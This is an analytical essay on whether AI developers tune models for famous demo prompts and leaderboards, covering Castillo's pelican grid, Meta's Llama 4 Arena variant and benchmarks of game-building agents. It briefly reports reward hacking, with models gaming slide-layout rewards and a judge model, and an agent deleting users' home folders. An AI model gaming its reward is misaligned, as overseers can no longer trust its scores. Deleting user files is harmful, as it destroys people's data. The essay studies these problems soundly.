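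The averages showed no sign that developers had trained for the prompt either. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and all seven models drew cats, whales and raccoons better. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, barely ahead of planes. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

These rankings can't show whether developers trained for the prompt, because a bicycle is much harder to draw than a skateboard. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in about two thirds of the bicycles. Pelicans and bicycles could still rank below the easy subjects even if a developer had trained hard on them. Planes did badly because the models often took "plane" in the prompt to mean a flat surface, and the second model found no vehicle at all in 25 of the 168 pictures.

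### Comparing the famous cell with its neighbours

To account for difficulty, Castillo asked whether a model draws a pelican on a bicycle better than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would predict. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two imaginary models and for the average of all models in a test.

| Average score | Model A | Model B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other animals on other vehicles | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
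| Pelicans on other vehicles | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Other animals on bicycles | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Model A scores 4.0 on ordinary combinations. It loses 0.2 points when the animal is a pelican and 0.4 when the vehicle is a bicycle. If the two difficulties add up, its pelican on a bicycle should score 4.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 3.4. It scores 3.9, which is 0.5 more than predicted.

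That surplus might not come from training on the prompt, since a pelican on a bicycle could be easier for every model than predicted. The last column lets us check this. For all models, the predicted score is 3.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 3.2 and the actual score is 3.1, so the combination is normally slightly harder than predicted. Model A's special advantage is therefore 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6 points. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences, because it subtracts one gap from another to remove whatever the two have in common.

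Castillo did the same for all seven models at once with a regression, a method that finds the set of effects that best fits all the scores together. In symbols, the score of one drawing is

score = L + D + P·p + B·b + C·p·b + chance

Here L is the model's general level, and D is the difficulty of that animal on that vehicle, which is the same for every model. p is 1 if the animal is a pelican and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the vehicle is a bicycle and 0 otherwise. P and B are the model's advantages over the average model on pelicans and on bicycles. C applies only when p and b are both 1, so it measures any extra advantage on the famous prompt.

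In a full grid, with every model drawing every combination equally often, C is equal to

(pelican on bicycle − other pelicans − other bicycles + everything else) for this model, minus the same sum for the average model.

For Model A, this is (3.9 − 3.8 − 3.6 + 4.0) − (3.1 − 3.7 − 3.3 + 3.8) = 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6, as before.

### What the regression found

The seven pelican effects, P, ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The bicycle effects, B, ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the effects on the famous cell, C, was significant. The largest was +0.35 for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least that far from zero about 12% of the time.

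Gemini's bicycle effect had a p-value of 0.022, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each model, and at that threshold chance alone would produce about one false alarm (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, far below Gemini's 0.022.

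Some critics had suggested that the models reproduce a memorised picture, because the pelican always seems to ride towards the right. Castillo found that it did so in all 21 drawings, and no other combination was unanimous. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings faced right, as did 78% of the pelicans. A combination that faces right nine times out of ten has an 11% chance of doing so 21 times in a row, so one such run among 48 combinations isn't remarkable. Sellers also tend to photograph bicycles from the right, where the chain and gears are, so the models have probably seen more pictures from that side. The scenery wasn't evidence of memorisation either, because prompts that nobody suspects developers of training for also produced repeated details. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

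In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026), a post that takes its title from Castillo's, Willison welcomed the experiment and said that his own spot-checks had never been nearly as diligent.

### What the experiment could have missed

The estimated effects for the pelican on a bicycle are imprecise because each rests on only three drawings per model. Castillo puts the 95% confidence intervals at about ±0.6 points on average. At that width, a real boost of 0.6 points, like Model A's, would be statistically significant only about half the time. For GLM-5.2, the published p-value implies an interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with either no special training or a boost that viewers would notice.

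More drawings of a pelican on a bicycle would have made the results more precise. If single drawings vary about equally across the grid, each model's three drawings of that combination account for nearly three quarters of the statistical uncertainty in its result. Nine more from each model would have added 63 drawings, about 6% of the total, and narrowed the intervals to around ±0.4. The whole experiment cost roughly $80, so these would have cost about $5. A fresh set of drawings from GLM-5.2 alone, the obvious model to retest, would not need a correction for 21 tests because the model would be chosen in advance.

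The regression also compares each model with the average of the seven. If all the developers had trained on the pelican to the same extent, the boost would have been included in D, the shared difficulty of the combination, and every C would still have been close to zero. The low rank of the pelican on a bicycle makes a large shared boost less likely but can't rule one out, since nobody knows how badly equally strong models would have drawn it without that training.

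Related subjects can also hide a boost. If training on pelicans improves drawings of herons and flamingos, and training on bicycles improves drawings of unicycles, the comparison drawings improve along with the pelican on a bicycle and the difference shrinks. A grid therefore needs some distant subjects, such as Castillo's whale.

Another weakness is that Castillo didn't test whether the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, would give the same picture the same score twice. Random scores would also have produced a null result, but these scores weren't random. Luna gave 20% of the planes a vehicle rating of 1 or 2, compared with 5% of the bicycles and none of the boats, scooters or skateboards. Luna also comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the seven models, but a general bias toward Terra's style would raise all of Terra's scores and cancel out in the comparison.

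The experiment is good evidence that none of these seven models had a very large advantage on the famous prompt alone. Some may have a small one, but a developer who trained for publicity would want an advantage people can see, and hardly anyone would notice a fifth of a point. The result doesn't cover the two models Topfi criticised, the small Qwen3.6 and Grok 4 Fast, because Castillo tested Qwen3.7-Max and Grok 4.5 instead.

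### Training on every animal and every vehicle

Model B in the table scores 0.6 points above the average in all four rows. Its special advantage on the famous prompt is (3.7 − 4.3 − 3.9 + 4.4) − (−0.1) = 0. It may be a better model in general, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of drawings of animals on vehicles. The calculation removes anything that raises scores across the whole grid, so it can't separate these two cases. Castillo acknowledges this and calls the second possibility "SVGmaxxing".

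Training on the whole category would also be the more sensible way to cheat, because the model would pass Willison's check with other creatures and the developer could truthfully say that it never trained for the pelican. The Hacker News commenter OtherShrezzing expects that some data supplier already sells a private set of well-drawn animals on vehicles. That is a guess without evidence, but such a set would be far more useful for training than the mostly bad pelicans on the public web.

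Whether this counts as cheating depends on how someone uses the score. A customer who needs illustrations for a website benefits from a model that has practised them, so the score is a reliable guide for that purpose. It misleads someone who takes it as a sign of general spatial reasoning or programming ability. The small Qwen model from April may be an example. It beat Opus 4.7 on both of Willison's prompts, but he very much doubted that it was the more useful model.

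A wider range of prompts is harder to train for. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by Tom Gally, who wrote 30 prompts with Claude's help and gave them to nine leading models. The prompts take the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]" and include an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer. For a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview drew a good engine with a butterfly near the chimney, while DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a floating brown pill shape and a butterfly that may have been on fire. For a sloth steering an excavator, Grok Code Fast 1 drew a green alien standing on grey blocks.

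A developer is unlikely to have practised butterflies and steam engines specifically, so Gally's collection is a better overall test of how well models draw. It is less useful for detecting whether a developer trained on a single prompt, because it doesn't cross every creature with every machine and so has no other butterflies or steam engines from which to predict that prompt's score. All 30 prompts also follow one template, so a model trained on creatures doing things might do well on all of them and still fail to draw a wiring diagram or a chessboard seen from a low angle.

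### Applying the grid to 3D games

Training on a whole category is a bigger problem for games than for drawings, mainly because people treat a working game as evidence of programming ability but rarely see a good drawing of a pelican that way.

Games also share more of their code than drawings do. Almost any Three.js game needs a camera, lights, controls, collision detection and a loop that redraws the scene. Training a model on Minecraft clones would therefore improve its racing games too, so a grid made up only of games would show broad improvement with no suspicious peak.

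This kind of training is feasible. Willison describes how Surya Narreddi used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a Qwen model paint watercolours with p5.js, a JavaScript drawing library. In their bouncing-ball experiment, Sun and colleagues likewise improved a small model's performance on combinations of features that it had been trained on only separately.

Developers also have commercial reasons to train for such prompts, since they now advertise 3D demos. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page shows a simulated city with terrain and traffic, built in code. In November 2026, Google presented a 3D browser game, made by Gemini 4 Carbon with several sub-agents, in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

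Willison has also added a prompt for a 3D scene, built in Three.js from real map data, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. Like the Tolkien scene that Karpathy offered as a successor to the pelican, it is a single published prompt, so people will soon wonder whether developers trained for it too.

A version of Castillo's grid for games would pair activities with worlds. The activities might be digging and stacking blocks, racing, shooting, herding animals and delivering parcels. The worlds might be an endless landscape of cubes, a city, the sea floor, a tiny round planet and the inside of a spinning cylinder. Digging and stacking blocks in the landscape of cubes is Minecraft, the famous combination. A model might build that game much better than its other digging games and cube worlds predict. If that gap is wider than it is for other models,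 the developer probably trained on Minecraft clones, or the training data contained many of them.

Screenshots would be a poor basis for the scores, because *WorldCoder-Bench* found that they showed practically nothing about whether a 3D world worked. Hidden checks of behaviour would be better, such as whether a parcel dropped on the far side of the planet stays there. They would also reduce the influence of attractive lighting, which a developer can train a model to add to everything.

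The cost would be much higher. A grid as large as Castillo's would cost around $13,000 at the price Rašić recorded for Claude Opus 5.5, about $13 a game. A grid of four activities in four worlds, with three models each making five attempts at every combination, would take 240 games and cost about $3,100.

Even a large grid of games would share the blind spot that Model B illustrates. To find out whether a developer has optimised for games as a category, testers need other tasks, such as writing a program that merges two customer lists or one that schedules hospital shifts. They can then repeat the calculation, this time comparing games with these plainer programs. Suppose a model passes 70% of the checks on games and 50% on the plainer programs, while the average model passes 50% and 48%. Its lead is 20 points on games but only 2 on the rest, so 18 points of its lead are specific to games.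 The developer may have had paying customers who make games, so that gap wouldn't prove that it set out to impress reviewers. Either way, the 2-point lead is the relevant one for a buyer who needs payroll software.

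## Llama 4 and training for visible results

A developer can use ordinary training methods to put a model ahead of its rivals at games but not at other tasks, without copying anyone's test or breaking a rule. But the best-documented case of a company tuning a model for its audience involves chat. In April 2025, Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in a public voting contest and released a different one.

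### From popular prompts to better demos

A developer that wants its model to do well on browser games can first collect the prompts people post after every model launch, such as requests for a Minecraft clone or a kart racer, and then have a model write thousands of variations.

The model then attempts each prompt several times, and software keeps the best attempt. The software can open every game in an automated browser, discard the ones that crash and have a model rate screenshots of the rest. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the best attempts, which makes it more likely to write similar programs.

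Reinforcement learning can go further, because it needs only a score and not a finished example. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the training software compares each answer's reward R with the others:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose functional checks and looks each count for half of the reward. A plain kart racer that passes 90% of its checks and scores 50% for looks gets a reward of 0.70. A prettier one that passes 60% and scores 95% for looks gets 0.775. If these are the only two answers in the group, training pushes the model towards the prettier game, even though it works less well.

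Researchers have published several rewards of this kind, with different safeguards. *WebVibe* (2026), a method for generating websites, gives equal weight to functional checks and appearance. Its appearance score measures how closely the site resembles reference pictures of its various states, and any state the program fails to reach scores zero. In *ReLook* (2025), a model judge rates screenshots from several moments, so it can detect some movement. A single invalid screenshot reduces the reward to zero. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates interactive pages for students, gives 40% of the reward to visual quality and 30% to content, and both judges work from a screenshot. *WorldCoder-Bench* found almost no relation between screenshot ratings and whether a 3D world worked, so for games the screenshot part of such a reward might do little except improve the graphics.

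A model can also learn to satisfy the judge that scores it. *AeSlides* (2026) compares two rewards for training a model to lay out slides: GPT-5-mini's scores for the rendered slides, and rules that software can check. GPT-5-mini gave higher scores to the model trained on its scores, but human judges and the newer GPT-5.2 preferred the other model. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. It can also happen without training if an agent keeps revising a game against an automated checklist.

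Finally, the developer chooses which version to release or enter in a contest. It usually has several candidates, and it's reasonable to prefer the one the public likes best. But the winner's score will tend to be too high, and customers may not get that version.

### Two versions of Maverick

LMArena runs a site, known in 2025 as Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a rating of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second but dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

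Testers soon reported that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, 2025.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the difference look larger than it was. The Decoder points out that many models had nearly the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a model that voters liked much less.

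Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version". According to the report, copied in the AI Incident Database, Meta hadn't explicitly broken the site's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on other services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 set-ups, and strongly denied that Meta had trained on test sets. His denial may well be true, since a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing the prompts they will use. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

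In an April 8 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, so its rating was genuine, but using that rating to advertise a different model was misleading. A game demo misleads in the same way if the developer made it with an internal version that customers can't use.

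### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it advertised. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to find unreleased models, and identified 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. A developer could look at all its scores and publish only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

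The site calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise votes into strengths and win probabilities. If models i and j have strengths π_i and π_j, the probability that i wins is

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with strength 3 therefore beats a model with strength 1 in 75% of contests. The site converts strengths into points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

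Every rating contains some noise because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants with a true rating of 1,300, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated variant will score about 1,315 despite being no better than the others. The expected overestimate is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

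Noise of 10 points is realistic, since roughly that much remains after 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents, ignoring ties. To see the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error, about ±20 points, overlap. That's correct, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

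### How large is the advantage?

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

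The dispute is mostly about how much the variants' scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from 10 variants requires about 65. LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of only about 5, which is close to the random error expected from 3,000 votes. LMArena's estimate is therefore about right if the variants are equally good, but the larger gains make sense only if voters actually prefer some variants to others.

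Real variants probably differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the true ratings of ten variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, the observed scores would have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. The best of the ten would then appear about 34 points above average. On average, about 27 of those points would reflect a real difference and 7 would be luck.

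LMArena sees the real part as a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. I think that's right, but only for users who share the voters' preferences and get the version that won.

The lucky part of a score shrinks gradually as new votes arrive. If every vote counts equally, a model that starts with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus still has nearly 7 of those points after 2,000 more votes. For models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release.

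Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that LMArena had told only certain developers about private testing. LMArena answers that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. A public rule can still favour large companies, because they have more variants to submit.

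Rankings can also change when old models stop appearing in the contests. The audit found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from them, although the site listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the second kind became common changed the final ranking. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Training on the voters' prompts

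Developers that take part in the contests also get training material, because they can record the prompts that visitors send to their models. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received about 30%.

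To measure how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
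|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, as expected from task-specific optimisation. LMArena objects that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings. But that correlation is for models in general, and training a model on one kind of prompt could weaken it.

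MMLU is also a rather distant comparison. A model could become much better at explaining a bug without answering more history exam questions correctly. The experiment is strong evidence that data from a test's audience raises scores on similar prompts, but weaker evidence that nothing else improved. For a claim about programming, a score on repository tasks would have been more useful than MMLU.

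### What developers disclose about web and game training

*V-GameGym* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 2,219 small games, says that models such as Claude 4 and GLM-4.5 focus on visual programming "to provide more intuitive demonstrations of model performance". It gives no evidence for this claim about the developers' motives.

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model of that name, gives better evidence that developers train models on output that people look at. It describes reinforcement learning on presentation slides written in HTML, the language of web pages. Part of the reward depends on the slide's layout after a browser has drawn it, and part on its visual features. During training, the model learned shortcuts such as cutting off text that didn't fit or manipulating the spacing. Z.ai therefore measured the rendered slide, which it says makes the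 evaluation robust to these tricks. When people compared GLM-5 with the older GLM-4.5, GLM-5 won 65% of the time on looks and 60% on content.

Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) discloses training data for turning visual input into working code, drawn from public collections and Alibaba's own synthetic examples. Customers ask for both slides and code based on pictures, so neither disclosure suggests that the developer was trying to mislead reviewers.

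*OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a university lab in Hong Kong, gives the most detailed account of training a model on games. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in three stages. First they trained it on public game code, documentation and tutorials, especially for Phaser, a JavaScript library for 2D games. Then they fine-tuned it on artificial examples, in which one AI model wrote the requests and another, MiniMax M2.5, wrote the solutions. In the last stage, the model wrote single components, such as collision detection, and earned rewards for passing unit tests (small automatic checks of one part of a program), regardless of how the result looked.

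The team tested each stage on 150 game prompts, running each prompt three times in the same harness. Build health measures whether a game loads and runs without serious errors. Visual usability measures whether it shows coherent, moving content. Intent alignment is the weighted share of requested features that a model judge finds in the game.

| Training so far | Build health | Visual usability | Intent alignment |
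|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Game code | 63.2 | 54.7 | 50.6 |
| Game code and solved requests | 63.5 | 55.7 | 52.5 |
| All three stages | 63.9 | 57.0 | 54.1 |

Specialised training on games did not greatly improve this model. All nine changes were gains, but of only 0.3 to 1.9 points, and the results come without margins of error.

The harness made a bigger difference. OpenGame's harness contains five families of game templates and a growing list of past errors with their fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.3 on intent alignment writing the games directly, 58.9 in the general-purpose coding tool Cursor, and 65.1 in OpenGame's harness. When the agent had to write its scripts from scratch instead of filling in the templates, the score fell to 53.5. A developer can therefore improve its demos considerably without changing the model, but the game templates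 won't help someone who later uses the same model on payroll software.

### Whether practice on games carries over

Training on games is legitimate product work if customers want games. A buyer with other needs would want to know whether the training also helps with repository tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested their model only on games, so their results don't show whether it does.

Training on games could help somewhat with other software. Many of the failures in generated games came from files that didn't agree with each other, for example when two files used different names for the same image, or a setting was missing. Similar mistakes break business software. The unit-test stage also rewarded correct logic, which every program needs. But knowing Phaser's commands doesn't help with a refund system, and the small model that Sun and colleagues trained on bouncing balls improved less on problems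 that were less like its practice.

*WebCoder* (2026) describes training that is closer to maintenance work. The agent creates, changes and repairs web applications, sometimes starting from an existing codebase. A separate program builds and runs the application, and the reward depends on whether it meets the requirements, including limits on changes to existing behaviour. The agent should therefore lose reward if it breaks an existing feature while adding a new one, a problem that doesn't arise when it builds a new game in an empty folder. This is a better reason to expect progress on repository tasks, at least for web software.

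A fairly simple, direct test would be to run Qwen3.5-27B and the game-trained version in the same general-purpose harness on repository tasks unrelated to games. Both models have the same origin, so differences in age and general strength wouldn't confuse the comparison. Similar gains on repository tasks and games would suggest that the training had taught general programming skills.

The test would have to be large. With 500 tasks and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two separate scores is about 6 points, which is more than the gain in intent alignment. Repeating the runs and comparing results task by task would reduce that margin. If it stayed too wide, a null result would be as hard to interpret as Castillo's for the pelican on a bicycle. Large developers are well placed to run such a test because they can save a copy of a model before and after each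 stage of training and publish both sets of scores.

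## A shooter built in stages, and changes to existing game projects

Training a model on games helps it with other software only to the extent that both require the same skills. Changing a finished program requires several skills that making a new game doesn't.

### Adding multiplayer saves to a finished game

Suppose a finished single-player mining game has 60 code files and several thousand players, and saves each player's world in their browser. The owner asks a coding agent to let friends share a world and to save it online.

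The agent first has to understand code that it didn't write. In a new game, it decides how to represent the player and writes everything else to match. In the mining game, dozens of passages of code refer to "the player", which was correct while there was only one. Monsters walk towards the player, so the agent has to decide which of four players they should chase. The clock stops when the player opens a menu, so one person reading a recipe would now pause the game for the other three.

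The files also have to be consistent with each other. A lump of ore in a shared world is shown on several screens, sent in messages to the server and stored in a database. If the old inventory code uses the name "ore" and the new database code looks for "iron_ore", players will load their world and find their bags empty. New games have this problem too, but there the agent can rename things, whereas here thousands of saved worlds already use the old name.

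Some requirements are missing from the prompt. Suppose two players open the same chest, which holds one diamond. Each browser reads a count of 1, gives its player the diamond and saves a count of 0, so there are now two diamonds. To prevent this, the server has to handle one request at a time and refuse the second. The owner didn't ask for that and won't notice the fault while testing alone. In a new game, the agent can fill most gaps with any sensible choice, although gaps still do some harm. In *GameGo*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded short game requests to include the most important rules, and people preferred the resulting games to those from the short requests in 86.6% of comparisons.

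A change also has to preserve existing behaviour. The mining game's players expect to open worlds they saved last year, play offline, and pause when playing alone. A test that checks only whether four friends can save a world would pass even if all of these features had stopped working.

Players can't tell on release day how easy a game's code will be to change later. A month later, the owner may want to add boats. If the agent put all the saving code in one place and gave each saved world a version number, boats need one new entry and a rule for older worlds. If it scattered the saving code across 20 files, someone has to find and change every piece.

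Finally, mistakes do more damage in an existing game than in a demo. A viewer can reload a demo that crashes, but if the new saving code overwrites an old world before checking that the conversion worked, a player loses months of building, and fixing the code later doesn't bring the world back. Agents do make destructive mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's July account of why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. In most cases, the agent had full access to the computer with no protective sandbox, and the model deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one.

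### A shooter in seven prompts

In late 2025, staff at Instant, a company that sells databases and other server software, ran an informal experiment that resembles the mining example. Stepan describes it in *Codex, Opus, Gemini try to build Counter Strike*. The staff asked three newly released models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to build a multiplayer shooter in stages. Each model ran in its maker's own harness with the default settings and added to its own earlier code.

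| Stage | What the prompt asked for | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first-person view in Three.js, with enemies to shoot | Codex called a function without importing it, then quickly fixed this |
| 2 | Enemies that look like people | None reported |
| 3 | A visible gun that recoils | Gemini's gun was transparent, which took a long exchange to discover |
| 4 | Sounds and death animations | None beyond an ambiguous prompt |
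| 5 | Several players who can see each other move | Codex and Claude needed further prompting |
| 6 | Shots that hurt other players | Codex and Gemini needed the testers to paste in error messages |
| 7 | A choice of five maps saved in a database, each with its own room | Codex made one database error, and Claude got stuck |

In the last stage, all three agents did well on the new parts: the selection screen, the database and the maps. The hard part was refactoring, which here meant restructuring the existing code so that one game could become several. Claude's game used React, a library for building web pages. React's useEffect feature runs a piece of code after the page appears and can run it again later. When Claude's code ran more than once, it created a second drawing area and left several animation loops running at the same time. If two loops move the player, the player goes twice as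 fast, even though each loop is correct by itself.

The earlier stages mostly added things, whereas this one changed when existing code had to start and stop. A game with a single room can run its setup code once and never clean up. Once players can move between maps, the program has to remove the old scene before it builds the next. A leftover loop may not produce an error message, in which case the testers couldn't use their usual fix of pasting the error back to the agent. They had to read the code themselves to help Claude continue. Stepan thinks a non-programmer would have been really stuck.

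Claude had also made the best-looking game, coming first in all four visual stages. It came first in one of the three multiplayer stages, shooting, but last in the other two and in an extra task. Someone who had chosen an agent after stage 4 would have picked Claude, the one that later needed a programmer's help.

That is a good illustration but weak evidence. Each agent had one run, and the testers, who sell the database the agents had to use, judged the results by eye. Only one agent found the refactor very hard, and each worked on its own code, so the tasks weren't quite the same. The scoring was also inconsistent, with Gemini third for shooting in one table and second in another. Gemini may have done well partly because it repeatedly ran the command that builds the program, which exposes many errors.

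The failure also didn't recur in early 2026, when Instant ran a similar series with GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 and neither model got stuck. The remaining faults were mainly in the physics. Players could shoot through obstacles in both games and walk through them in Codex's, and two of Claude's maps had four-walled enclosures that players couldn't escape.

### Changing someone else's game

The agents in Instant's experiment worked on small programs they had just written. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes to projects that other people had made. Its 333 tasks use Godot, a free game engine, which is software that provides a game's graphics, physics and sound, and an editor for building it.

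The team started from popular YouTube tutorials and a written tutorial site, keeping only tutorials with a public, openly licensed project. A coding agent used 88 of these to write tasks, each with a starting project, an instruction and tests. In a sample of 41 early tasks, 43% had no problems, 50% had minor ones and 7% had serious ones. One minor problem was a test for something that wasn't in the instruction. The team used another round of AI checks to fix the common mistakes. Eight people then reviewed every task, removed bad ones and wrote variations, such as asking for a running animation instead of a walking one.

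A typical task is to add a small map to the corner of the screen. The correct solutions change 4.7 files and 114 lines on average, more than three times as much as in SWE-bench. The tests run inside Godot and check directly whether, for example, an object is in the camera's view, two objects have touched, or a particular animation is playing in a given frame. No model judges the solutions, so the same solution always gets the same result.

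Gemini 3 Pro solved the most tasks, 53.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 52.0%. Both models are old by late 2026. Chi and colleagues describe the tasks as "relatively simple by design". Simple tasks can still involve changes to many files, since a standard tutorial step can involve changes to several. The tutorials and their solutions were public, so contamination may have raised the scores.

Agents did best on game rules, such as enemy behaviour and collisions. Eight agents solved an average of 51.4% of these tasks, compared with 38.4% for 3D graphics, 33.0% for 2D graphics and 32.0% for menus and other interfaces. The graphics work differs from that in a demo, where the agent usually makes its own shapes and anything attractive will do. In these tasks, it often has to use pictures that someone else drew. Many games store a character's movements as rows of small pictures in one image, and agents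 often picked the wrong ones, such as walking when the task called for attacking. They also attached parts of a game in the wrong place or dropped the signals that connect one file to another.

Chi and colleagues let agents see their work in two ways, through a tool that takes a screenshot of the Godot editor and through instructions for recording a video of the running game. With both, GPT-5.4 improved from 41.1% to 52.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28.8% to 34.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 50.1% to 53.8%. With 333 tasks, two separate scores near 50% can easily differ by 7 points through chance, so only GPT-5.4's gain is convincing by itself, though most models improved. GPT-5.4 mini did better with video alone (43.2%) than with both (39.0%), perhaps because the editor doesn't show the game camera's view.

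Kimi K2.5 solved only 18.9% of these game development tasks without visual feedback, but it scored 91.3% on Design2Code, a test of reproducing web pages. Chi and colleagues conclude that skill with web interfaces doesn't transfer to game development. The gap alone can't prove that, because the two tests also differ in difficulty and scoring. A model may be equally skilled at both kinds of work and score lower on one because its tasks are harder.

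### What happens as the project grows

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares how newer models perform on smaller and larger projects. In each of its 72 tasks, an agent adds or rebuilds game rules in a Godot project. Some tasks involve one rule in a tiny game written for the test, some combine several rules, and the rest use a real project. The table gives average sizes and the share of tasks solved in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

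| Kind of task | Files in the game | Lines in the game | Lines in a correct solution | Claude Opus 5 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 5 | 316 | 63 | 61.9% | 45.2% |
| Several rules | 5 | 421 | 136 | 53.6% | 31.5% |
| Real project | 209 | 17,599 | 316 | 43.5% | 21.7% |

All twelve models did worse at each step. Part of the reason is length, since the correct solution for a real project is five times as long as for a single rule. But agents also spent a much larger share of their actions reading files in the real projects, which suggests that finding the relevant existing code was part of the difficulty.

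For some models, performance on the small tasks was a poor guide to performance in real projects. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and an August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 11 of the 21 single-rule tasks, but they solved 3, 7 and 8, respectively, of the 23 tasks in real projects. These are small numbers from single runs, so the ranking of the three could change.

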